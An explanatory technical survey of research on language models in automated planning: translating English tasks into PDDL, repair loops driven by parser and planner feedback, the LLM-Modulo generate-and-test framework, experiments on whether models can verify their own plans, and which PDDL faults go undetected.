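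In 2023, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had a language model write the domain file one action at a time. According to Rosa, Santos and colleagues in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, error messages from a PDDL validator and corrections from people then improved the result. In 2024, Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp introduced NL2Plan, which works without human corrections. It produces both the domain file and the problem file from a short text in a fixed series of stages. The model also reviews each action against a checklist, which includes checking for missing preconditions.

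Tests on well-known domains can make models look better at writing PDDL than they are. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues point out that chatbots can now often reproduce the whole Blocksworld domain file from memory. The team therefore wrote 24 new domains by hand, eight at each of three levels of difficulty. In one, firefighters clear debris and rescue people from a building, and a firefighter holding debris can't move until they put it down.

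The nine models in the test received a summary of the domain, its predicates and its object types, and had to write only the actions in the domain file. In the least detailed version of the test, they received only the name and parameters of each action. They could revise their work up to three times in response to error messages from a parser, a program that checks whether a file is well-formed PDDL.

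Most of the resulting files parsed. When the models had a one-line description of each action and could revise earlier actions, 94% of their files for easy domains parsed, 89% for medium ones and 71% for hard ones.

Far fewer described the right rules. For the 16 easy and medium domains, the researchers had a planner generate up to 100 plans for each of two tasks, first with the original domain file and then with the model's version. They counted the two files as equivalent only if every plan from each was valid under the other, so a single invalid plan was enough to fail. The best result in any setting was 5 of 16 domains, by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. That result came from the setting that gave the model the least information, where an action's name may not determine all its preconditions, so some of the failures may reflect missing information rather than poor modelling. But when GPT-5-mini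 wrote the actions one at a time, it matched 4 of 16 domains with or without the one-line descriptions.

The hard domains include actions whose effects depend on circumstances or apply to every object of a kind. For four tasks per domain, the researchers took one plan from each file and checked whether it was valid under the other file's rules. The best model on this measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had both plans pass in 34% of the 32 tasks. Across all nine models, the most common fault was rules that were too permissive, so that a correct plan worked under the model's rules but the plan found with them broke the real ones. In the firefighter domain, for example, omitting one precondition would let the planner send firefighters through the building while carrying debris.

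### What parser and planner messages can repair

In a repair loop, a program checks the model's PDDL and sends any error message back to the model, which revises the file. A parser checks the file first. If the file parses, the planner looks for a plan and reports a failure if it finds none. The loop ends when the file passes or the model runs out of attempts. Rosa and colleagues also stop if the model returns the same file twice, since further attempts are then unlikely to help.

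GPT-4's first problem file for P1 had one error of each kind. A parser that knows the domain file would reject "empty" as an unknown predicate. The missing fact about b1 would get past the parser, because the file is still well-formed without it, but the planner would catch the error because it makes the goal unreachable. If the file gave the goal as b5 on b3 when the user wanted b3 on b5, neither program would detect the mistake, because that goal is also reachable.

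Parser messages alone make a large difference to whether a file can be used at all. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models write domain files for about 100 existing domains. They compared three ways of dividing the work and allowed up to three rounds of repair. The table gives the average share of files that parsed.

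| What the model writes at a time | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| One action | 64.9% | 93.3% |
| The parameters, preconditions or effects of one action | 61.1% | 92.7% |

The first row understates how well the models did, because a common error was an incomplete list of the PDDL features that the file uses, which a simple program could complete. The method in the second row used such a program.

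Repair fixed some kinds of error much better than others. When the models wrote one action at a time, syntax errors fell from 175 to 43 across all models, and undeclared or conflicting names from 105 to 10. Errors in types and the number of arguments rose slightly, from 35 to 40. The parser reports only one error at a time, so fixing one may have exposed the next.

A file that parses can still have the wrong content. The researchers compared each action with the original using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when an action lacks facts it should have or includes facts it shouldn't. After repair, the files written one action at a time averaged 70 for effects and 64 for preconditions. More rounds of repair made the files worse overall. One likely reason is that the repair prompt contained only the faulty file and the error message. Without the original description, a model can make the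 file parse by changing what an action means.

A language model can also check for errors that a parser can't detect. The same researchers added a review with an NL2Plan-style checklist to the action-by-action method, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the actions. When the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed them, it suggested changes to 81% of the actions, and the score for preconditions fell from 66 to 55. The reviewer often recommended removing facts that the action needed.

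In ALPSBench's questions about faulty actions, models given no examples in the prompt identified a fact that didn't belong in an action 55% of the time, but a missing fact only 45% of the time. This matters because missing preconditions make a domain file too permissive, which was the most common fault in the files models wrote for the hard domains.

Planner messages can reveal errors that get past the parser. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, use these messages in a loop to correct problem files for a given domain file. In their Logistics example, the model declares the package, the truck and the destination correctly but omits the connection between two locations. The file parses, but the truck can't move. The planner's report points to the missing connection, and the system prompts the model for the smallest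 edit that makes the task solvable.

They tested the loop on NL-PDDL-Bench, their collection of about 460,000 pairs of descriptions and problem files from 13 domains. They fine-tuned four models on such pairs, then allowed up to five rounds of repair on 1,000 new tasks. The table gives the share of parsed files for which the planner found a plan.

| Model | Original model | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and repair |
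|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For the first three models, nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning, and repair added between 0.6 and 3.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss-20b worse, and repair only brought it back to its original performance. The experiment didn't test repair without fine-tuning.

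The high scores after fine-tuning also come from favourable conditions. A program wrote all the descriptions from templates, and the test tasks came from the same 13 domains as the training data. Large tasks were still a problem. On tasks with around 40 objects, the planner succeeded about 42% of the time after fine-tuning and repair, compared with about 9% with the original models.

### PDDLCoder

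*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of feedback and lets the model decide when to use each. It works like a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs in a loop. It takes English descriptions of the domain and the task, plus the names of the actions and their main parameters, and has to write both PDDL files, including all the predicates, preconditions and effects.

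The model can create, read and edit files, and the system rejects any edit that causes a syntax error. It can also run two syntax checkers and a planner. If the planner finds the task unsolvable, it reports which actions can never apply and whether the goal can be reached. The last tool is a critic, a separate call to a language model that reads the plan and the English descriptions but not the PDDL. The critic checks the plan for steps that break the task's stated or implied rules. The model can use these tools for up to 50 rounds.

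The researchers tested PDDLCoder on 106 tasks from four domains, Hanoi, Elevator, Satellite, and Ring and Peg. In Ring and Peg, which they created for the study, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. They ran each final plan in a simulator that follows the true rules, so a plan that worked only under the model's own PDDL didn't count. The table shows what happened when they removed some of the tools, with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the model.

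| Tools available | No valid PDDL | Valid PDDL but no plan | Plan fails in simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| File editing, syntax checkers and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| All tools, including the critic | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

When the model received messages from the syntax checkers and the planner, the number of tasks that ended without a plan fell from 19 to 5. But the number of working plans rose by only five, while the number of failed plans rose from 19 to 28. The messages helped the model write PDDL that the planner could solve, although the PDDL often still described the wrong rules.

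The critic accounted for most of the improvement, adding 22 working plans. Sixteen of these were in Ring and Peg, where models often left out the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another one. A domain file without that rule is well-formed and easy to solve, so neither the syntax checkers nor the planner detects the omission. Someone who reads the plan alongside the description can see the problem at once. In Hanoi, the number of working plans fell from 17 to 15 with the critic, but each version ran only once per task, so a difference of that size could be chance.

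Letting the model choose its tools also seems to help. When the researchers ran the same tools in a fixed order, only 60 plans worked, although the two versions had different numbers of attempts. NL2Plan, which also follows a fixed order, solved 48 tasks with the same model. It produced no valid PDDL for 34 tasks, partly because it can't correct a badly formed action name once it has chosen one. It also gets feedback on its plan only once, so it can't check whether its correction worked. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 79 tasks by planning directly when simply told to reason step by step, so for this model, translation did better than direct planning only with thorough repair.

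PDDLCoder's results also depend heavily on the model. Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 65 of the 106 tasks. It wrote valid PDDL for 98, but as the critic it often overlooked faults in the plans, and 31 plans failed in the simulator. Meta's Llama 4 Scout solved none, because it could rarely correct its syntax errors and often repeated the same rejected edit until it ran out of rounds.

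## Language models that propose plans to an external verifier

PDDLCoder's most useful tool was a critic that checked finished plans for faults. Generate-and-test systems such as LLM-Modulo depend entirely on such checks, because they have no planner to search for the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues named LLM-Modulo after satisfiability modulo theories, a technique in which a general solver proposes solutions and specialised solvers check them.

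### How the loop works

1. The model receives the task and proposes a complete plan.
2. A converter, often the language model itself, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. The critics test the plan.
4. If every critic that checks correctness accepts the plan, the system returns it and stops.
5. Otherwise, a controller merges the criticism into a new prompt and the model proposes another plan. The system gives up when it has used its budget, typically 10 or 15 rounds.

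GPT-4's own plan for P1, the five-block task, fails at the fourth move. VAL, acting as the critic, would stop there and report that b5 is not clear. The controller would then send GPT-4 this message along with the failed plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which check correctness, from soft critics, which check style or preferences. A hard critic can be a simulator, a program that adds up costs, or the plan validator VAL. A soft critic might judge whether a plan suits the user's tastes or would make sense to someone watching a robot carry it out. A language model can serve as a soft critic because its mistakes in that role can't cause an invalid plan to be accepted.

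Critics can reject a plan without giving a reason, name one fault, list all the faults or suggest a change. The controller can pass on one critic's message at a time, summarise them all, or ask for a different kind of plan. The last option matters because the model could otherwise use up its budget on versions of the same wrong plan.

Besides proposing plans, the model can help a user complete a vague request, list the critics that a task needs and help write their code. It can also help an expert write VAL's domain file, which the expert then checks once per domain.

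People don't take part in the loop itself. Repeated prompting would take too much of their time, and someone who keeps correcting the model may end up doing the planning without noticing. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues.

Some researchers now use the name more loosely. *SokoBench* (2026) applies it to a translate-then-solve system, in which the model writes a Sokoban problem file for a planner to solve. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) keeps the original loop, with a robot planning system as the verifier.

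### The argument for guessing and checking

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. They doubt that a model can reason its way to an answer, because it uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. They also point to test results from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 produced a valid plan for only about 12% of tasks on average across the domains tested, and did worse when the researchers disguised the names.

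Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that language models retrieve approximate plans from what they have learned. This retrieval provides useful knowledge about which actions exist and what they do, but combining the actions so that none undoes what another needs is a separate skill. People can easily miss the difference in tasks such as planning a wedding, where a reader judges whether the plan sounds sensible and nobody executes it step by step.

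Many researchers expected language models to be better at checking plans than at writing them, because checking takes far less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the difference in computation wouldn't help a system that retrieves its answers instead of computing them. They therefore want the model to guess plans and external programs to check whether the plans are correct.

They also criticize systems such as LLM+P, which they think waste the model's knowledge by using the model only as a translator. A planner can handle only tasks that its input language can express. A critic in LLM-Modulo, by contrast, can be any kind of program, or even a person. The researchers compare these critics to the specialists in NASA mission planning, who each confirm only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

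Using external critics to check a language model's plans is an advantage for requirements that are easy to check but awkward to describe to a planner. The system can still enforce only the requirements for which someone has provided a critic. Kambhampati and colleagues also accept that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on tasks it can handle.

### GPT-4 with VAL

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the loop on classical planning tasks, with GPT-4 proposing plans and VAL checking them. On its first attempt, with one example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of Blocksworld tasks and 14% of Logistics tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with VAL's feedback it reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names.

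The 2023 study also tested whether a model's faulty plans are useful to a planner. The researchers gave them to LPG, a planner that starts with a candidate plan and removes its flaws one by one. On average, LPG needed far fewer search steps with these plans than with an empty or random plan. This supports the view that the model's plans contain useful information even when they are wrong.

### Travel and scheduling

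The next experiments used tasks in everyday English. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks with budgets and other constraints. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The prompt lists all the available flights, hotels and restaurants, so the model doesn't have to look anything up.

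The critics check the plan's format, hard constraints such as the budget and room type, and common-sense requirements such as not repeating a restaurant. A typical message is that a hotel requires a longer stay or that a breakfast isn't in the data. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with only some of the critics, at 1.1% to 2.8%, but these percentages represent only two to five trips.

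The critics were the benchmark's own scoring code, so the model received feedback from the program that would later score its answers. In a real application, someone would have to write the critics first. GPT-4 Turbo wrote several of them from a description of their purpose and the data, and these needed only small corrections.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to newer models and three more kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single direct answer and with ten rounds of the loop.

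| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (180 requests) | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Routes through 3–10 cities (1,600) | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city (1,000) | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a free time in calendars (1,000) | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The loop helped both models on every kind of task, but they still did poorly on hard ones. On the 200 routes with ten cities, Claude went from 8 correct answers to 15 and GPT-4o from none to 6.

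### o1 with a verifier

In their 2024 study of o1, Valmeekam and colleagues also put the two reasoning models into a loop with a sound verifier. They used their hardest test sets, including the 110 Blocksworld tasks with up to 20 blocks, on which o1-preview had done poorly when it planned alone. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The number of rounds is in brackets. The researchers stopped adding rounds when the improvement levelled off or, for the city routes, because of the cost.

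| Task | o1-preview alone | o1-preview in the loop | o1-mini alone | o1-mini in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110 tasks) | 23.6% | 98.2% (7) | 0.9% | 10.0% (4) |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% (7) | 10.9% | 12.7% (4) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points (50) | 64% | 94% (10) | 50% | 84% (15) |
| TravelPlanner (180) | 10% | 65% (10) | 1.7% | 41.1% (10) |
| Routes through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% (4) | 1% | 3.5% (4) |

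On the Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview failed three quarters on its first attempt but solved almost all of them when a program pointed out its mistakes. With the same kind of help, o1-mini still failed nine in ten. The loop's success therefore depends heavily on which model proposes the plans.

### Feedback or extra attempts

A model in a loop gets both criticism and more attempts. To separate the effects of the two, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, varied the feedback GPT-4 received after a wrong answer. They gave it 100 tasks from each of several domains, including Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In the simplest condition, GPT-4 received the original prompt again each time, with no mention of its earlier attempts, until a sound verifier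 accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| Up to 15 attempts with a verifier, same prompt each time | 28 | 40 | 68 |
| Up to 25 attempts with a verifier, same prompt each time | 42 | 44 | 72 |
| Verifier says only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 |
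| Verifier names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 |
| Verifier lists every error | – | 34 | 83 |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This is clearly true of graph colouring, where feedback added nothing to 15 plain attempts. It is less true of Blocksworld, where extra attempts raised the score from 40% to 68% and naming the first error raised it to 87%, a further gain too large to attribute to chance. One plausible reason is that a message about a Blocksworld plan identifies the exact action to change, whereas learning that an expression equals 12 instead of 24 gives little help in finding the right expression.

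Gundawar and colleagues got a similar result when GPT-4o-mini looked for free times in calendars. Specific criticism worked better than a bare rejection, but naming one fault worked about as well as listing them all. Asking for several candidate answers in each round helped even more, raising the share of problems solved after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. In TravelPlanner, having the controller remove rejected hotels from the prompt, instead of relying on the model to avoid them, raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%.

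The o1 experiment didn't include a condition with plain repeated attempts, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what they could achieve. If a model solves a share p of tasks on each independent attempt, n attempts solve at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of them, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. For o1-preview on hard Blocksworld, with p = 0.236 and n = 7, the limit is about 85%. The loop reached 98%, so the feedback, or seeing its own failed plans, probably helped. The effect is even clearer for o1-mini on TravelPlanner, where the limit is about 15% and the loop reached 41%. In Sokoban, the limit for o1-preview is 61% and the loop reached 44%, so extra attempts alone could account for the gain. Valmeekam and colleagues note that they can't tell how o1 uses the criticism, because OpenAI hides its reasoning traces.

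### Can a model check its own plans?

The last row of the table above is the main evidence that language models can't check plans reliably and so need an external verifier. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, its score in graph colouring fell from 16% to 2% because it rejected almost every correct colouring. The loop therefore discarded good answers and continued until it ended with a bad one. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its criticism also mentioned links that weren't in the graph.

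Self-criticism raised GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld tasks from 40% to 55%, contrary to the paper's claim of a collapse in performance. GPT-4 judged plans better in this domain but was still unreliable, accepting 64 of 345 wrong plans and rejecting 24 of 155 correct ones.

In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much larger gains in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning prompt contained 16 solved examples in PDDL. After each plan, they used a second prompt to have the same model go through the actions in order and, for each one, look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The loop allowed up to ten rounds of criticism. In one of their examples, the model found that its ninth action picked up a block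 that it had covered in the sixth.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, along with the result when a validator replaced the model's own judgement. In Mini-Grid, a robot has to use keys to find its way through rooms.

| Tasks | No criticism | Self-criticism | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
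| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder tasks | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, its score on the smaller Blocksworld tasks rose to 89.3%, close to the validator's result. Self-criticism also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on these tasks from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. It didn't help the smaller Gemma 2 27B in Blocksworld, so the method seems to require a fairly capable model.

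Differences in the prompt explain much of the disagreement. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of their critique prompt and measured the effect on Blocksworld tasks with three to seven blocks. The full prompt, with no examples, raised the score from 56% to 80%. Without the domain file, the score was 74%. Without the three-step instructions as well, it was 64%, and without the request to verify each action, it was 58%, barely above the 56% scored with no critique. The useful part of the prompt was the procedure for checking a plan, which is the same one VAL follows.

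The team also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates of Stechly and colleagues and one solved example. With these prompts, self-criticism raised the score only from 18.5% to 19.2% in English, and from 40.3% to 47.3% in PDDL. The gains were larger in both when the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the PDDL score rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. A newer model was therefore not enough by itself, and how the prompt described the task and the checking procedure mattered at least as much.

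The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Self-criticism can improve plans considerably when a capable model has the exact rules and simulates each action, which is evidence against the claim that models can't usefully check plans at all. This doesn't overturn the graph colouring result, because the DeepMind team tested only planning tasks. The model is also still not a sound verifier, since most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that it accepted and a validator would have rejected.

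### What acceptance guarantees

A plan that passes sound hard critics is guaranteed to be correct only in the respects those critics check. For example, the goal in the task about meeting friends is to meet as many as possible, but apart from the format check, the only critic tests whether each meeting is feasible. A plan that meets three friends when five are available would pass.

Because the loop isn't complete, it can also leave many solvable tasks unsolved. On the routes through ten cities, o1-preview still failed more than four fifths of the tasks after four rounds, although other tests that allowed more rounds suggest that continuing might have helped. The loop also can't establish that a task has no solution. If every proposal fails, either no plan exists or the model hasn't generated a valid one. A plan validator can't distinguish these cases, whereas a complete planner can.

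### The premise after 2025 and 2026

The claim that language models can't plan by themselves is harder to defend now than it was in early 2024. The best models of 2026 solve about as many competition tasks as strong planners, at least when the tasks use ordinary names. The theoretical argument about fixed computation per token doesn't rule this out, because a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder task. In a footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues set aside step-by-step prompting and training, arguing that they change the nature of the original prompt or training, but reasoning models rely on such changes.

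Members of the same group had already revised their description by late 2024. In their o1 study, Valmeekam and colleagues call o1 an approximate reasoner and a much better, though still fallible, source of proposals for the loop. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes models' planning abilities as contested and cites the models' failures on longer problems as a reason to use external verifiers.

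A verifier is useful even if models can plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and where a domain file exists, VAL can identify an invalid plan before anyone acts on it. A better model also makes the loop more useful, because the model needs fewer attempts to find a valid plan. None of the loop experiments described here used a model newer than o1, so we can't tell from them how much feedback would help the models that now rival planners.

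## Where each method's errors fall and which are noticed

A success rate counts failures but doesn't show what they look like to the user. The model may write a plan that breaks off halfway, the planner may report that no plan exists, or a plan may pass every automatic check and still be wrong. The last kind of error is silent, meaning that no program in the system warns the user about it.

### When the model writes the plan

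When VAL finds an unmet precondition in a plan, the cause is often that the model lost track of the state at an earlier step. GPT-4's answer to P1, which Liu and colleagues print in full, is an example.

| GPT-4's move | Towers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. b5 from b3 to the table | b3–b4–b2–b1; b5 |
| 2. b3 from b4 to b5 | b4–b2–b1; b3–b5 |
| 3. b4 from b2 to the table | b2–b1; b3–b5; b4 |
| 4. b2 from b1 to b5 | impossible, because b3 is on b5 |
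| 5. b1 from the table to b2 | – |
| 6. b4 from the table to b1 | – |

Five of the six moves match the planner's plan, including the detour that sets b4 on the table and picks it up later. The only error is where b2 goes, and the plan would have worked with b2 on the table or on b3. GPT-4 had put b3 on b5 two moves earlier, so it probably failed to account for that move rather than misjudging the task as a whole.

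Liu and colleagues found similar errors in other domains. In Floortile, GPT-4's plan moved a robot to one tile and then had it paint a tile that wasn't adjacent. In Storage and Termes, its plans broke the rule that a robot can't put its load down on the spot it occupies. GPT-4 mostly failed in the same way whether or not the prompt included a solved example.

Such tasks are hard because one action changes what the next can do. Kambhampati and colleagues report that language models guess workable plans more often when researchers relax the rules so that actions no longer interfere with one another. A plan can also obey every rule but never reach the goal. The fine-tuned model described earlier produced such plans in new domains, where they wandered or looped.

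With correct PDDL files, VAL finds all of these errors. Without them, the errors may go unnoticed until someone carries out the plan. A robot following GPT-4's answer to P1 would have taken most of the tower apart before it got stuck. Kambhampati and colleagues mention a news story about travel guides, mostly generated by language models, that disappointed buyers who mistook them for usable plans.

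### Judging single actions and judging what is reachable

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that language models need separate abilities to answer two kinds of question. In P1, whether the arm can put b2 on b5 now depends only on the current state. Whether b1 can ever end up on b2, and what has to happen first, depends on everything the arm could do later.

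One study tested eleven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on ACPBench Hard, a benchmark of eight question types with 130 questions each, drawn from 13 PDDL domains. The models answered directly or reasoned step by step, and most also worked as agents that recorded visited states and dead ends in files.

The team analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns an ability θ to each test-taker and a difficulty b to each question. If planning were a single ability, the chance of a correct answer would be σ(θ − b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers compared this with several alternatives, and the best fit, after a penalty for extra parameters, was a model with two abilities:

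p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two terms are multiplied, a strong θ₁ can't make up for a weak θ₂. The first ability, operational reasoning, covers whether an action applies and what state it leads to. It improved with larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, covers reachability and landmarks. It barely improved with either, and the agents' notes didn't help.

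The statistical evidence for two abilities is modest, since the two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly and the single-ability model predicted 84.7%. The researchers therefore also varied the help that the language models received. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3.5 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the middle column, the model wrote a program to list the possible states. In the last column, the researchers supplied correct results from such a list.

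| Question type | Step-by-step reasoning | Model's own program | Correct list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating a plan | 93.1 | 55.4 | 94.6 |
| State after an action | 76.2 | 13.1 | 74.6 |
| Applicable actions | 39.2 | 27.7 | 43.8 |
| Reachable facts | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 |
| Reachable actions | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

Giving the model a correct list helped most with reachable facts, which suggests that it could use such a list but not produce one. But the list didn't help with landmarks, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation. The two abilities aren't clearly separate either, because the model also had trouble naming all the actions that apply in a single state.

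The distinction matters for generate-and-test because VAL's messages concern single actions. A message such as "b5 is not clear" identifies what the model needs to change. If a Sokoban plan pushes a box into a corner, VAL reports no error at that step, because the push is legal. It reports only that the final state misses the goal. Blocksworld has no such dead ends, since the arm can always undo its moves. This may be one reason why, in the experiment with o1-preview, the loop solved 98% of hard Blocksworld tasks but only 44% of the Sokoban tasks.

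Huang and colleagues didn't test large commercial models, which they say might behave differently. The competition results suggest they might, since GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, where the worker has to plan for the whole route before passing the gate.

### Three faults in the problem file for P1

When the model translates instead, its mistakes are in the PDDL files. P1 shows how much the effects of these mistakes can vary. Each row of the table describes one change to the correct problem file.

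| Fault | Parser | Planner | VAL, using the same files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(empty)` instead of `(arm-empty)` | reports an unknown predicate | doesn't run | – |
| `(on-table b1)` missing from the initial state | accepts the file | reports that no plan exists | – |
| `(on b4 b1)` missing from the goal | accepts the file | returns a plan of ten actions | accepts the plan |

A parser that doesn't check names against the domain file might accept `(empty)`, but the initial state would then lack `(arm-empty)`. The arm couldn't lift anything and the planner would find no plan, so the user would still notice the error.

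Without `(on-table b1)`, the arm can never lift b1. The task has no plan even if delete effects are ignored, so a planner can detect the problem almost at once. The user learns that no plan exists, but not necessarily whether a fact is missing or the task really is impossible.

Dropping `(on b4 b1)` from the goal makes the task slightly easier than the real one. The planner can return the first ten actions of the correct plan and stop with b4 on the table. An optimal planner would certify, correctly, that no shorter plan exists for the task in the file. VAL would accept the plan because it reads the same incomplete goal. Of the three faults, only this one gives no sign of failure. To find it, a person or program has to compare the file or the plan with the English description, as the critic in PDDLCoder does.

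### Why some faults are silent

The Blocksworld domain file requires facts to be true, never false. In domains like this, a plan that works from a given state also works when additional facts are true. Faults that remove facts or add requirements can therefore only rule out valid plans, while faults that add facts or drop requirements can allow invalid ones.

| Type of fault | Examples | Possible result |
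|---|---|---|
| File too strict | missing initial fact, missing add effect, extra precondition, extra goal | no plan, or a valid plan that may be longer than necessary |
| File too permissive | extra initial fact, missing delete effect, missing precondition, missing goal | a plan that fails in the real task |

An extra `(clear b1)` in P1's initial state would make the file too permissive. The planner could then pull b1 out from under b2 and place it on top, which saves two actions. A robot couldn't carry out this plan, so the error would show up during execution. But the plan that leaves b4 on the table would run without a problem, so the error behind it could remain hidden even after execution.

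If the model replaces one fact with another, the file becomes too strict in one respect and too permissive in another, so either result is possible.

### Which faults models make

In LLM+P, most failures came from missing initial facts, as in Floortile. A person had written the domain files, so the rules were correct. When a model writes the domain files too, the rules can also be wrong.

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models write both files from English descriptions. (These are not the Huang and Zhang of the ACPBench study.) They examined random samples of 20 failures by hand for the most natural-sounding descriptions of Blocksworld and Logistics.

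Weaker models often failed on syntax. All 20 of the Blocksworld failures examined for Llama 3.1 70B contained syntax errors, but only three of 20 did for the smaller Gemma 2 27B. A typical mistake was writing "preconditions" where PDDL requires "precondition". Such errors are easy to notice because they prevent the planner from running.

GPT-4o made far fewer syntax errors. Its most common errors were incorrect facts in the initial state or goal of the problem file, although that file looks easier to write than the domain file. In the domain file, it often got an action's effects wrong. For example, its "unstack" didn't make the block underneath clear, so b3 in P1 would never become clear and the planner would find no plan. It also swapped the two blocks in the preconditions of "stack", a mistake that was harder to notice and led to plans that failed under the real rules.

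Natural descriptions made omissions more likely. A person who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing covers it, so the descriptions omit the fact that it is clear. Huang and Zhang found that models often left it out of the PDDL too.

### Solvable but wrong

Many early evaluations ran a planner on the generated files and counted the translation as successful if the planner found a plan. That test would accept P1 with its last goal missing. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a benchmark that checks whether a generated problem file describes the right task. It has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files from Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile, and the domain file is always given.

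Two files with different goals can describe the same task, so the check can't just compare their text. In P1, adding `(arm-empty)` to the goal changes nothing, because the arm can't be holding any of the five blocks once the other goal facts are true. The program first expands each goal to include every fact that is true in all the goal states the planner could reach. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and facts and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure.

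When GPT-4o had no examples in its prompt, 96.1% of the files it wrote parsed, 94.4% were solvable and only 24.8% were correct. Nearly 70% therefore produced a plan for the wrong task. A user who relied on the parser and planner to catch errors would have noticed only about one in thirteen of the faulty files.

Generating files until the planner finds a plan for one would hardly improve accuracy, because a solvable file can still be incorrect. Only about 26% of the solvable files were correct, so if further attempts were like the first, the share of correct files could rise only from 24.8% to about 26%.

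Fewer than 70% of the resulting plans may fail, because a file that Planetarium counts as wrong can still produce a valid plan. Planetarium requires exactly the right set of goal states, so it rejects a file whose goal is too strict. For example, adding `(on-table b2)` to P1's goal would rule out one of the three valid arrangements, but any plan for the stricter goal would also solve P1. Many of the descriptions are also abstract, asking for a tower of a certain height rather than listing the facts, and models did worse on these.

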